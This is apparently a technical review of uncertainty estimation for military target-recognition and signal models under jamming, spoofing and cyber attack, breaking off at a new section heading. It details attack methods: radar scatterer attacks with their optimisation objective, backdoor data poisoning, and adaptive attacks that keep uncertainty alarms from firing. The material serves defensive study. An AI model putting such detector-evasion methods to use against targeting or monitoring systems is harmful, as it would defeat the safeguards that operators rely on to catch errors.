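# Uncertainty quantification for AI models under cyber attack and electronic warfare

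## Electronic attack, cyber attack and what it means for a model to be uncertain

Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how likely a machine-learning model's output is to be wrong, or how large its error may be. A radar classifier that uses one reports a vehicle type along with a number for how far an operator should trust that label. Armed forces use models to recognise targets, classify radio signals, estimate positions and monitor computer networks, and an enemy who knows this will try to corrupt the models' inputs. If the estimated uncertainty rises when the enemy interferes, the system can raise an alarm, withhold its answer, switch to another sensor or hand the decision to a person. If it stays low, the estimate does harm because it makes a wrong answer seem more credible.

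Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies used for radio, radar, satellite navigation and infrared sensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides it into electronic attack (degrading or denying an enemy's use of the spectrum), electronic protection (preserving one's own use) and support (finding and identifying emissions). Attack mostly means jamming, which drowns out a signal, or spoofing, which imitates one.

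Cyber attack reaches its target through networks and code. US doctrine treats it as separate from electronic attack, but in practice the two overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019) describes the EC-130H Compass Call, an aircraft that normally jams radars and communications but has also sent computer code to wireless devices by radio. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Army, concludes that no clean boundary is feasible. It suggests describing a hostile transmission by the layer at which it works: its power, its waveform (modulation and timing), the protocol that governs the exchange, or the message it carries.

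Those layers also affect a model's uncertainty. A jammer that relies on power buries the signal in noise, so a classifier's input contains evidence that its prediction may be unreliable. Fake telemetry, one of the message attacks that Olson and colleagues list, can arrive as a strong, clean signal in the correct format. If a model examines only the waveform, its input then contains no sign of the attack.

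### Where a perturbation enters

A perturbation is any change to a model's input, training data or weights, whether it occurs naturally or is caused by an enemy. The effect an enemy can achieve depends heavily on which of these they change.

The easiest place for an enemy to reach is the physical scene in front of the sensor. An enemy can set out decoys, place metal corner reflectors that show up as bright spots on radar, or print an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead an image model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues flew a drone over a Jeep carrying such patches. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the models. In a purely digital test, the patches cut detection rates to nearly zero across three models. On the real vehicle,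 they worked when the drone flew low but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimates that patches used against an aircraft at a realistic distance would have to be at least as large as football fields.

Jamming and spoofing act a step later, on the signal as it travels to the receiver. Against imaging radar, an enemy with the right transmitter can add noise or false objects anywhere in the picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a transmitter can fool the human analyst as well as the model, so an enemy who has one has little reason to limit it to subtle noise that fools only the model.

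After the receiver, measurements travel to the model over a data link or network. An enemy with access to that link can alter individual pixels or numbers, as most academic attacks assume. The RAND team left this out of their scenario, partly because someone that deep inside a military network could do more destructive things. That is a fair reason to give the threat lower priority, but the threat remains. The team also notes that small manipulations would let an intruder keep access to the network, and an intruder might well prefer a targeting system that makes unnoticed errors to one that visibly crashes.

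The remaining entry points lie in the model itself. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or modifies training samples. One form plants a backdoor by adding a chosen pattern to some training samples, so that the attacker can later trigger an error by showing the finished model the same pattern. Attackers can also change the stored weights, for instance through a supplier who delivers a tampered model, or through federated learning, where many participants train one model together and any of them can send a malicious update. Both routes are a problem for uncertainty methods. A model that learned the trigger in training is unlikely to register it as unfamiliar, and tampered weights produce the uncertainty score as well as the answer.

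### Random damage and chosen damage

Rain, thermal noise, a failing amplifier and a flipped memory bit all perturb a model by accident. Engineers can sample such disturbances, measure how often each occurs, and report an average error rate that will roughly hold next month. But an opponent chooses the perturbation and will look for the rare one that does the most damage.

A radar experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. They trained a model to find and name military vehicles in radar images and scored it by mean average precision, which rewards both locating an object and labelling it correctly. The model reached 57%. Simulated corner reflectors scattered at random through the scene left it at 57%. The same reflectors placed on the vehicles brought it down to 32%. Tests with random placement would have certified the model as immune. (Retraining on images with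 reflectors restored it to 56%, at least until the enemy tries something else.)

Intent alone doesn't determine how hard an attack is to handle, though. A jammer emits broadband noise deliberately, but the effect on the classifier's input is much like that of a weak signal in poor conditions, and methods built for random noise may still work. The difficulty grows with the attacker's knowledge of the model. NIST calls attacks made with full knowledge of the system white-box, those made with little or none black-box, and those in between gray-box. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection. In a small test on everyday photographs, the RAND team's attacks cut a model's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had its exact weights, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training data.

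The hardest opponent is the adaptive attacker, who knows about the uncertainty score and designs the attack to defeat both the model and the score. It is unclear how often any of these opponents would succeed in the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

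### Probability, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier outputs a predictive probability for each class it knows, such as 90% tank and 10% truck. In an ordinary neural network, these probabilities come from the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023) argue in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* that it is a mistake to read the largest probability as the model's confidence, as people often do, because such models give high scores to misclassified inputs and to inputs from classes absent from their training data. Part of the problem is that the probabilities must add up to one, so a classifier that knows only tanks and trucks must divide 100% between them even when the radar signal comes from a barn.

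Entropy condenses the probabilities into one number. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and at its maximum when every class has an equal share: 1 bit for two classes, 2 bits for four. High entropy shows that the model is unsure without showing why.

There are two broad reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it; a blurred image of two similar vehicles is the usual sort of example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, should produce the epistemic kind. To tell them apart one needs several versions of the model, each a plausible result of the same training. Each version, or draw,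 gives its own prediction for the same input, and the standard decomposition compares them:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of the individual entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The difference in the last line is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's weights. It measures how much the predicted probabilities vary between draws of the weights, and it is zero if all the draws give the same probabilities.

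Suppose there are two classes and every draw gives 50/50. The average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each draw has the same entropy, so the mutual information is 0. The draws all indicate that the input is ambiguous. Now suppose half the draws give 99/1 and the other half 1/99. The average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each draw has an entropy of only −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. That leaves about 0.92 bits of mutual information, because the two halves predict opposite classes with near certainty. The table adds two further cases.

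| Predictions of the draws | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half 70/30, half 30/70 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| All 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When all the draws give 99/1, both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero, whether or not the answer is right. An attack that pushes every draw towards the same wrong class therefore does not show up in any of these numbers.

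The 70/30 case illustrates a weakness raised by earlier critics and repeated in Gillis and Trappenberg's *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). The draws disagree, since they favour opposite classes, but because neither is confident, the formula counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Using few draws also limits which pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values are possible, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. With two draws, one at 100/0 and one at 90/10, their formulas give a total of 0.286 bits, of which 0.234 is aleatoric and 0.052 epistemic. Their proof for two classes implies that no other pair of draws with that total has a larger epistemic part. So when the draws are few and confident, disagreement adds little to the epistemic part unless the draws favour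 different classes. In their image experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest networks. An alarm threshold tuned on a small network may therefore never be reached on a larger one.

Researchers still dispute how much this matters in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites work in which mutual information successfully detected out-of-distribution inputs and misclassifications. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators performed close to chance once the data contained appreciable aleatoric uncertainty. A contested radio spectrum is noisy, so the second finding is more worrying for military use, and it would be unwise to judge a system under jamming by its mutual information alone.

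Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric for one model and epistemic for another. Jamming may be an example. The uncertainty from a jammed signal may be aleatoric for a classifier trained on such signals, because the noise is familiar, but epistemic for one trained without them.

### Where the draws come from

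A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data D to a posterior, p(w | D). The prediction for an input x is then an average over all plausible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size, so engineers fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, draw weights from it, and average the results. Variational inference, the common version of this method, doubles the number of parameters to learn. It also tends to settle around a single solution. A large network has many different sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, so a method that samples only near one of them will understate how much their predictions differ.

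Monte Carlo dropout gets its draws with less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step so that they don't come to depend on one another. If the engineer leaves it on after training, repeated passes over one input give slightly different predictions, and their spread serves as the uncertainty. The method needs no second model and no change to training beyond ordinary dropout layers. However, the thinned-out networks are similar to one another, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, where an unfamiliar attack would probably fall.

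A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that engineers train separately on the same task from different random starting points. The networks arrive at different solutions, which makes their disagreement on unfamiliar inputs more useful. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. An ensemble of five also needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single network, which is a bigger problem on a small drone than in a data centre. The benchmarks behind the ensembles' reputation mostly test blur, noise and other corruptions of graded severity, or images from a different collection, so they don't show which method performs best against a deliberate attacker.

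Other designs do not need sampling. Evidential networks, for example, estimate a distribution over the class probabilities in a single pass, so they suit sensors with little computing power.

### Judging an uncertainty score

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model can do well on this measure and still be useless. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and trucks, a model that always assigns 50% probability to each is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish them.

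The Brier score detects this. For two classes, it is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The 50/50 model scores 0.25, and a model that always gives 90% to the correct class scores 0.01. Confident errors raise the score sharply, since a probability of 99% on the wrong class gives a squared difference of 0.98 for that input.

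Good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable under attack. Engineers can rescale a trained model's confidence to match its accuracy on a held-out set, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the recalibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the data shift.

When the score is used as an alarm, the true positive rate is the fraction of altered inputs that set it off, and the false positive rate is the fraction of clean inputs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at all thresholds gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC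 of 1.

Researchers often report AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. An operator does have to choose one, and how many of the resulting alarms are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose an alarm has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and one input in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are hostile and 95 of those trigger the alarm, along with 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. AUROC also averages over false-alarm rates that no crew would tolerate, so a detector can score 0.95 and still be unusable.

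Selective prediction puts the threshold to a different use. The model answers only when its uncertainty is below the threshold and otherwise abstains. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage, and a risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among the answers changes as coverage shrinks. What counts here is the ordering. If the errors have the highest uncertainty, abstaining removes them first; if they sit in the middle of the pack, the model discards good answers and keeps bad ones. This is why Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, concludes that calibration alone cannot repair ranking errors. A rescaling that turns every 99% into 90% can make the confidence more honest while leaving the same inputs at the top of the list. (Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, offers a guarantee instead, on assumptions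 an attacker can break.)

Abstention gives the enemy a second target, the model's uncertainty signals. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate these signals to hide errors or deny service, even while the model's accuracy stays high. A jammer that makes a classifier abstain on every input makes it useless without causing any wrong labels.

### From a score to a mission

Robustness and resilience are easy to confuse. A model is robust if its answer stays right under a perturbation. A system is resilient if the mission survives when the answer is wrong or missing, either because the system keeps working with reduced capability or because it fails safely and recovers. A system can therefore be resilient even if its classifier is fragile, and one with a fairly robust classifier can still fail completely the first time that classifier is wrong.

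Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a calculation. Suppose a patch on a moving vehicle fools the model in 99% of video frames. The model would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, which they think is enough for a good tracking algorithm to follow it. An accuracy of 1%, though disastrous as a robustness result, may therefore be adequate for tracking. But the estimate depends on the correct identifications being evenly spaced. A patch that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, which is almost identical, so the gaps between correct identifications could be much longer than three seconds.

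They also draw on the Second World War, when new radars and new devices to defeat them quickly replaced each other. The advantage went to the side that was faster to notice that the enemy had beaten a system, withdraw it and field another. They expect the same of AI, and estimate that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and hours to send out as a software update. Detecting the attack is the only step they could not put a time on. They say it depends on luck, on how often someone makes a spot check, or on statistical alerts. An uncertainty score could serve as such an alert, and that may be a better reason to want one than any improvement in the model's accuracy.

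For an uncertainty score to be useful against an attack, four conditions must hold. The perturbation must change the score, and the change must be large enough to cross a threshold that engineers set beforehand, at a false-alarm rate the crew can tolerate. Crossing the threshold must then trigger a response, and that response must leave the mission better off than the unflagged answer would have. Most published experiments measure the first condition and some measure the second, but they usually don't describe the response. A drone that stops using satellite navigation after a spoofing alarm needs another way to hold its course, and a classifier that abstains needs an analyst with time to look.

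## Radar images: a Bayesian classifier that flags altered targets

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses as it flies, records the echoes at successive points along its path, and combines them as if one long antenna had collected them all. Because a longer antenna gives finer detail, the picture is much sharper than the physical antenna could produce on its own. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke, which makes it useful for finding military vehicles.

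Radar images are hard to read. Each pixel records the strength of an echo, so metal corners show up as bright spots, and a vehicle casts a dark shadow where the pulses don't reach. The same tank can look different from another angle, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images. Armed forces therefore want software to do this, a task called automatic target recognition. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detection, which finds possible targets in a wide scene, and classification, which names them.

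In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), Ye, Kannan, Prasanna and Busart, of the University of Southern California and the Army Research Laboratory, tested whether a classifier's uncertainty could reveal that an enemy had tampered with the target. They believe they were the first to use a Bayesian neural network for this purpose in radar target recognition.

### Reflectors instead of pixels

Many attacks on radar classifiers use a method developed for photographs, in which the attacker slightly changes pixels all over the image. To do this to a radar image, an enemy would have to break into the radar's processing system. It is much easier to attach scatterers, which are objects that reflect radar signals, to the vehicle. A few well-chosen scatterers can change the pattern of bright spots that the classifier relies on.

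*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) introduced a simulated attack of this kind. On average across eight networks, one scatterer fooled the classifier 53.7% of the time, two scatterers 77.1% and three 87.2%. But the method often placed scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, where little radar energy would reach them, so they would barely show up in a real image. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced the On-Target Scatterer Attack, which requires all scatterers to sit on the vehicle, where they would also move with it.

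The attack describes each scatterer by seven numbers: its strength, two position coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. A physical model turns these numbers into a radar image of the scatterers alone, and the attacker adds this to the image of the vehicle. A search then adjusts the numbers to maximise

L(F(X + I(Θ)), y) + (λ/N) Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here X is the original image, I(Θ) is the image of N scatterers with parameters Θ, F is the classifier and y is the true class. The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. The position score S for each scatterer is highest on the vehicle, and λ sets its weight. The search stops when every scatterer is on the vehicle and the classifier's confidence in the true class is low, for example under 10%.

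This attack is more realistic than altering pixels, but it is still simulated. It adds two pictures together, which ignores how real echoes reinforce and cancel each other. It also assumes a stationary vehicle and a fixed viewing direction, and an enemy on the ground may not know that direction. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption about direction and modelled the radar's imaging process in more detail. Four reflectors then fooled a standard network 69.1% of the time, assuming the attacker knew the network. According to the paper, nobody has yet physically demonstrated this type of attack on a SAR system.

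### From disagreement to an alarm

In their 2024 study, Ye and colleagues trained three network designs as Bayesian networks by variational inference: AConvNet, which other researchers had designed for this kind of radar image; LConvNet, a larger version of AConvNet; and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. For each image, the system averages the predictions from several draws of the weights to get the label, and uses the mutual information as the score. It warns the operator if the score is above a threshold.

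The operator chooses the threshold indirectly, by stating the highest false alarm rate they will tolerate. The system computes scores for 50 clean and 50 altered images and tries each of the 100 scores as a threshold. It discards any threshold that exceeds the tolerated false alarm rate on the clean images, and keeps the remaining one that catches the most altered images. The alarm sounds when a score exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold makes detection less sensitive and reduces both true and false alarms. Ye and colleagues state the reverse in their text, but their algorithm is correct.

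The altered images used to set the threshold came from the same attack, with the same number of scatterers, as those used to test it. A defender in the field wouldn't have such examples, but could set the threshold using clean images alone. Both rates rise as the threshold falls, so the best choice is essentially the lowest threshold that the clean images allow. However, the defender couldn't determine what detection rate to expect against a different attack.

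The small number of clean images is a bigger problem. At a tolerance of 10%, five of the 50 may set off the alarm. Five out of 50 is consistent with a long-run false alarm rate from about 3% to 22%, so a crew that asked for 10% might get twice that.

### What the alarm caught

The experiments used MSTAR, a public set of radar images that the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, among them tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Ye and colleagues trained on 2,747 images, from which they cut 27,000 random patches, and had 2,425 images for testing. The attack did severe damage to all three classifiers:

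| Scatterers on the vehicle | AConvNet | LConvNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| One | 47.7% | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two | 15.5% | 15.6% | 22.2% |
| Three | 8.0% | 12.8% | 17.1% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so AConvNet did worse than guessing when the attacker used three scatterers.

To test the alarm, the team built three sets of 500 clean and 500 altered images, one for each number of scatterers, and ran each network on each set. The area under the ROC curve was close to 0.9 in all nine tests. With false alarms held to 10%, the system caught 66% to 86% of the altered images, and at 20% it caught 81% to 92%.

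These figures appear to count every altered image, including the many single-scatterer ones that the network still classified correctly. Failing to flag one of those does little harm. The danger is in images that are misclassified and not flagged, and the study doesn't report how often that happened.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

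where π is the fraction of images that someone has altered, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Take 10,000 images of which 1 in 100 is altered. At the 20% setting, the system catches 81 to 92 of the 100 altered images, but it also raises an alarm on 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the alarms are real. The table applies the formula to other cases, with the ranges covering the lowest and highest detection rates in the study.

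| Altered images | Real alarms at 10% false alarms | Real alarms at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test sets) | 87–90% | 80–82% |
| 1 in 10 | 42–49% | 31–34% |
| 1 in 100 | 6–8% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7–0.9% | 0.4–0.5% |

Catching more altered images would barely help. If 1 in 100 images were altered and the system caught all of them at the setting with a 20% false alarm rate, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real. The false alarm rate has to come down. For half the alarms to be real at that frequency, with 80% of attacks caught, it would have to be about 0.8%. Fifty clean images are too few to tune for that rate, because a single false alarm among them is already 2%.

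At the 10% setting, an alarm still raises the chance that an image is altered from 1% to between 6% and 8%. That may justify a second look if someone has time to recheck a tenth of all images.

### Showing the analyst where to look

To help with that second look, the system produces a saliency map after an alarm, marking the pixels that contributed most to the classification. Ye and colleagues reason that a few scatterers can change the result only if each has a large influence, so they should be among the marked pixels. To make the map, they adapted guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's output to the pixels that supported it. They compute one map for each draw of the weights, average the maps, reduce the value of pixels on which the draws disagree, and keep only the highest-scoring pixels.

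With 10 pixels marked, the maps covered between 23.5% and 73.6% of the scatterers, depending on the network and the attack. With 50 pixels the range was 54.9% to 90.7%, and with 100 it was 68.9% to 94.4%. Images with three scatterers were the hardest. The team recommends marking at least 50 pixels.

The scatterers were always on the vehicle, and any reasonable saliency map would mostly mark the vehicle, so a fairer baseline for these hit rates would be pixels picked at random from the vehicle. The study doesn't include that comparison. The hit rates look more impressive against the whole image, because a hundred pixels is only 1.3% of the 88 × 88 images that the networks received. The maps also always mark the same number of pixels, which is a drawback when there are so many false alarms. An analyst who opens a clean image after a false alarm will see 50 suspicious pixels there too, and the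 study didn't test whether analysts could tell a false alarm from a real alteration.

### Do attacks push images into unfamiliar regions?

The argument for using mutual information is that an attack pushes an image away from the ordinary radar images in the training data and into a region where the network has learned little. Different draws of the weights should therefore disagree there. Ye and colleagues took this idea from Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), which deals with ordinary photographs.

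The evidence in that paper was modest. On pictures of cats and dogs, mutual information separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an area under the curve of 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the attack. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in the uncertainty of a network trained on handwritten digits, where the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense. An attacked image that falls in a hole is unlike the training data but still gets a low uncertainty score.

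Even the modest result did not survive. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the code and found several errors, including badly cropped noisy images. After they fixed these, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. They then ran their own tests on half-clean, half-attacked sets, rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the rest. A useless score would give 50% and a perfect one 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, three types of Bayesian network scored between 20% and 23%. The networks were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, although the attacker had tried only to cause wrong labels. (A more exact and far more expensive Bayesian method did better on handwritten digits, at 63%.)

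One plausible reason the same score reached about 0.9 on radar images is that the attacks differ. Feng and colleagues spread faint changes over the whole image, whereas a scatterer attack adds a few distinct bright objects, which may be more unusual inputs for the network. If so, the score might flag any strange object on a vehicle, whether or not an enemy computed its position. Placing scatterers at random on the vehicle would have tested this. Crews routinely strap fuel drums and spare track to their vehicles, and these might then cause false alarms.

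The attack's stopping rule may also have helped the detector. Stopping once the true class falls below 10% may leave an averaged prediction with high entropy, and mutual information can never exceed that entropy. If the attacker continued until one wrong class reached 99%, the entropy over ten classes would be at most about 0.11 bits, and so would the mutual information. An attacker could do this by running the search for longer, without knowing that the detector exists. The study didn't test such an attack, nor one aimed directly at the uncertainty score.

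The paper also doesn't specify which network the attack was computed against. Three scatterers cut accuracy from over 97% to between 8% and 17%, which suggests that the attacker had the networks in the table or very close copies. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), three-scatterer attacks computed on a substitute network fooled the real targets only 26% of the time on average, or 35% with an improved method. But the attacker could have used either the averaged Bayesian prediction or an ordinary, fixed-weight version of the same design. If the attacker used the fixed-weight version, nothing in the search would have made the Bayesian network's draws agree on the wrong answer, so their disagreement would partly reflect a poorly aimed attack. The detection rates would then overstate how well the method detects attacks by an enemy who has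 the Bayesian network itself.

### Correcting the label instead of flagging it

Most other recent work tries to classify attacked images correctly without flagging them. One approach is to include attacked images in the training data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FACTUAL*, did this with scatterer attacks and report high accuracy on both clean and altered images. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three MSTAR classifiers on pixel attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The classifiers were 75% to 84% accurate against a stronger version of the attack and 92% to 98% accurate on clean images. The researchers mainly aimed to fit such networks onto small, low-power chips of the kind a satellite might carry. Efficiency also matters for Bayesian methods, which run the classifier many times on each image.

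*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach against the On-Target Scatterer Attack. A generative model takes the suspect image and draws the same vehicle as it might appear to the radar from other directions. A classifier then labels each of these views, and the most common label is chosen. The redrawing is meant to preserve the vehicle's identity while removing the attacker's scatterers. With three scatterers, accuracy was 30.5% without the defence, 75.3% with one generated view and 85.6% with ten. An older defence, which adds random noise to the image and takes a vote, reached at most 27.6%.

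This is a large improvement against the attack that the Bayesian alarm only flags. But the test used just 500 images, and Brignac and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work. A generative model that has learned the MSTAR vehicles may also redraw an unknown vehicle as a familiar one, removing the strangeness that an uncertainty score is supposed to detect. The generated views might provide an uncertainty score if the system reported how much their labels disagreed instead of only the winning label.

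Researchers study uncertainty itself less in radar target recognition, and they don't always use it to warn of an attack. For example, *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses an evidential network to help a detector adapt to radar images whose resolution differs because of a change in equipment, not because of an enemy.

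### Beyond the MSTAR collection

All the accuracy and detection figures in the 2024 study come from MSTAR, which is an easy test. In the standard setup, the radar looks down at the vehicles at 17° below the horizontal for the training images and 15° for the test images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions, with test angles of 30° and 45°, but these cover only three or four vehicle types.

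A network can also do well on MSTAR when the vehicle is hidden. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each image, leaving a thin frame of ground, and a modern network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs in ways the network can learn. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that a classifier that relies on the background can appear robust to changes in the target, because the target has little effect on its output.

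Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer image collection covering 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, to test how changed conditions affect accuracy. One network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on to 22.8% on new ones. In a separate test within familiar scenes, accuracy fell to 57% on average when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, to 39% at 30°, and to 26% at 45°.

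Those drops came from ordinary changes of place and angle, with no enemy involved. Such changes make the alarm unreliable as well as the label, because the alarm's threshold depends on clean images from the same collection as the training data. In a new scene, nearly every image is unfamiliar. If the uncertainty score works as intended, it will rise on clean images and give the crew too many false alarms. If it doesn't rise, most of the wrong labels will go unflagged. The 10% false alarm rate doesn't hold in either case.

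Missing training images can hurt a network more when only some vehicle types lack them than when all types do. Shaya trained networks on all 40 vehicle types but left out images of ten of them at the test angle. When the nearest images of those ten were 45° away, the networks named them correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. They mistook the ten for one of the other 30 types 89.5% of the time, apparently because they had learned to associate the angle with those vehicles. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the experiment did not measure confidence, so a Bayesian score might have flagged some of them.

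Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard. The radar's operators know the angle from which they took each image and which angles their training library covers for each vehicle. The system can therefore refer an image to an analyst whenever any vehicle it is considering has no training images from a similar angle. This would not detect scatterers, but an enemy cannot change the viewing angle by attaching objects to a tank, as they can with a score computed from the image.

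## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate itself

An enemy who can change the uncertainty score computed from an image may not need to change the label. Suppose a decoy already fools a target classifier, and only the classifier's high uncertainty would send the image to an analyst. The enemy then only has to lower the uncertainty.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguished two kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty, so that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs pass as reliable. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that the system or its operator discards good answers. For an input x and an uncertainty measure U, both look for the change δ that minimises

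γ · U(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence attack. The budget ε limits the size of the change. In image experiments it is usually the most by which the attacker may alter any pixel, often stated in grey levels, the 256 steps of brightness in an ordinary image. The true label appears nowhere in the expression, so an attacker can pursue either goal without knowing whether the model's answer is right.

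A wrong uncertainty estimate is harder to identify than a wrong label. If a model gives 70% to "tank" and the vehicle is a tank, that one case can't show whether 70% was right. Ledda and colleagues therefore judge the estimates across many cases. Uncertainty should be higher where errors are more likely, and an attack succeeds by making this no longer true. Most experiments therefore measure how reliably wrong answers receive higher uncertainty than right ones.

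### Why a test against an unaware attacker proves little

Ledda and colleagues describe an early detector and the attack that defeated it. Feinman and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to flag altered CIFAR-10 photographs, and caught 96% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack to fool the classifier while keeping the dropout variance below the alarm threshold. It succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed notably large changes to the images.

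The 96% was measured correctly, but it depended on the attacks tested as much as on the detector. Experiments by Ledda and colleagues suggest why those attacks were so easy to detect. As an attack pushes an image towards a wrong class, the uncertainty first rises because the image is nearing the boundary between two classes. It falls again once the label has flipped and the model grows more confident in the wrong class. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to continue past the flip, and so tends to stop where the uncertainty is high. (The search in the radar study may have stopped there too.) An adaptive attacker continues past the flip, which lowers the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues also cite an attack by Grosse and colleagues that aims for more than 95% confidence in the wrong class with no more uncertainty than the original image had.

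The detection rate that matters against an enemy is the lowest one that any feasible attack can force. Testing one fixed attack gives only an upper bound on that rate. Even if that rate is low, the detector may be worth having if evading it forces the enemy to make larger changes, which people or other sensors might notice. To show that, a study has to run adaptive attacks and report how large the changes had to be.

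### Ruining the confidence without changing an answer

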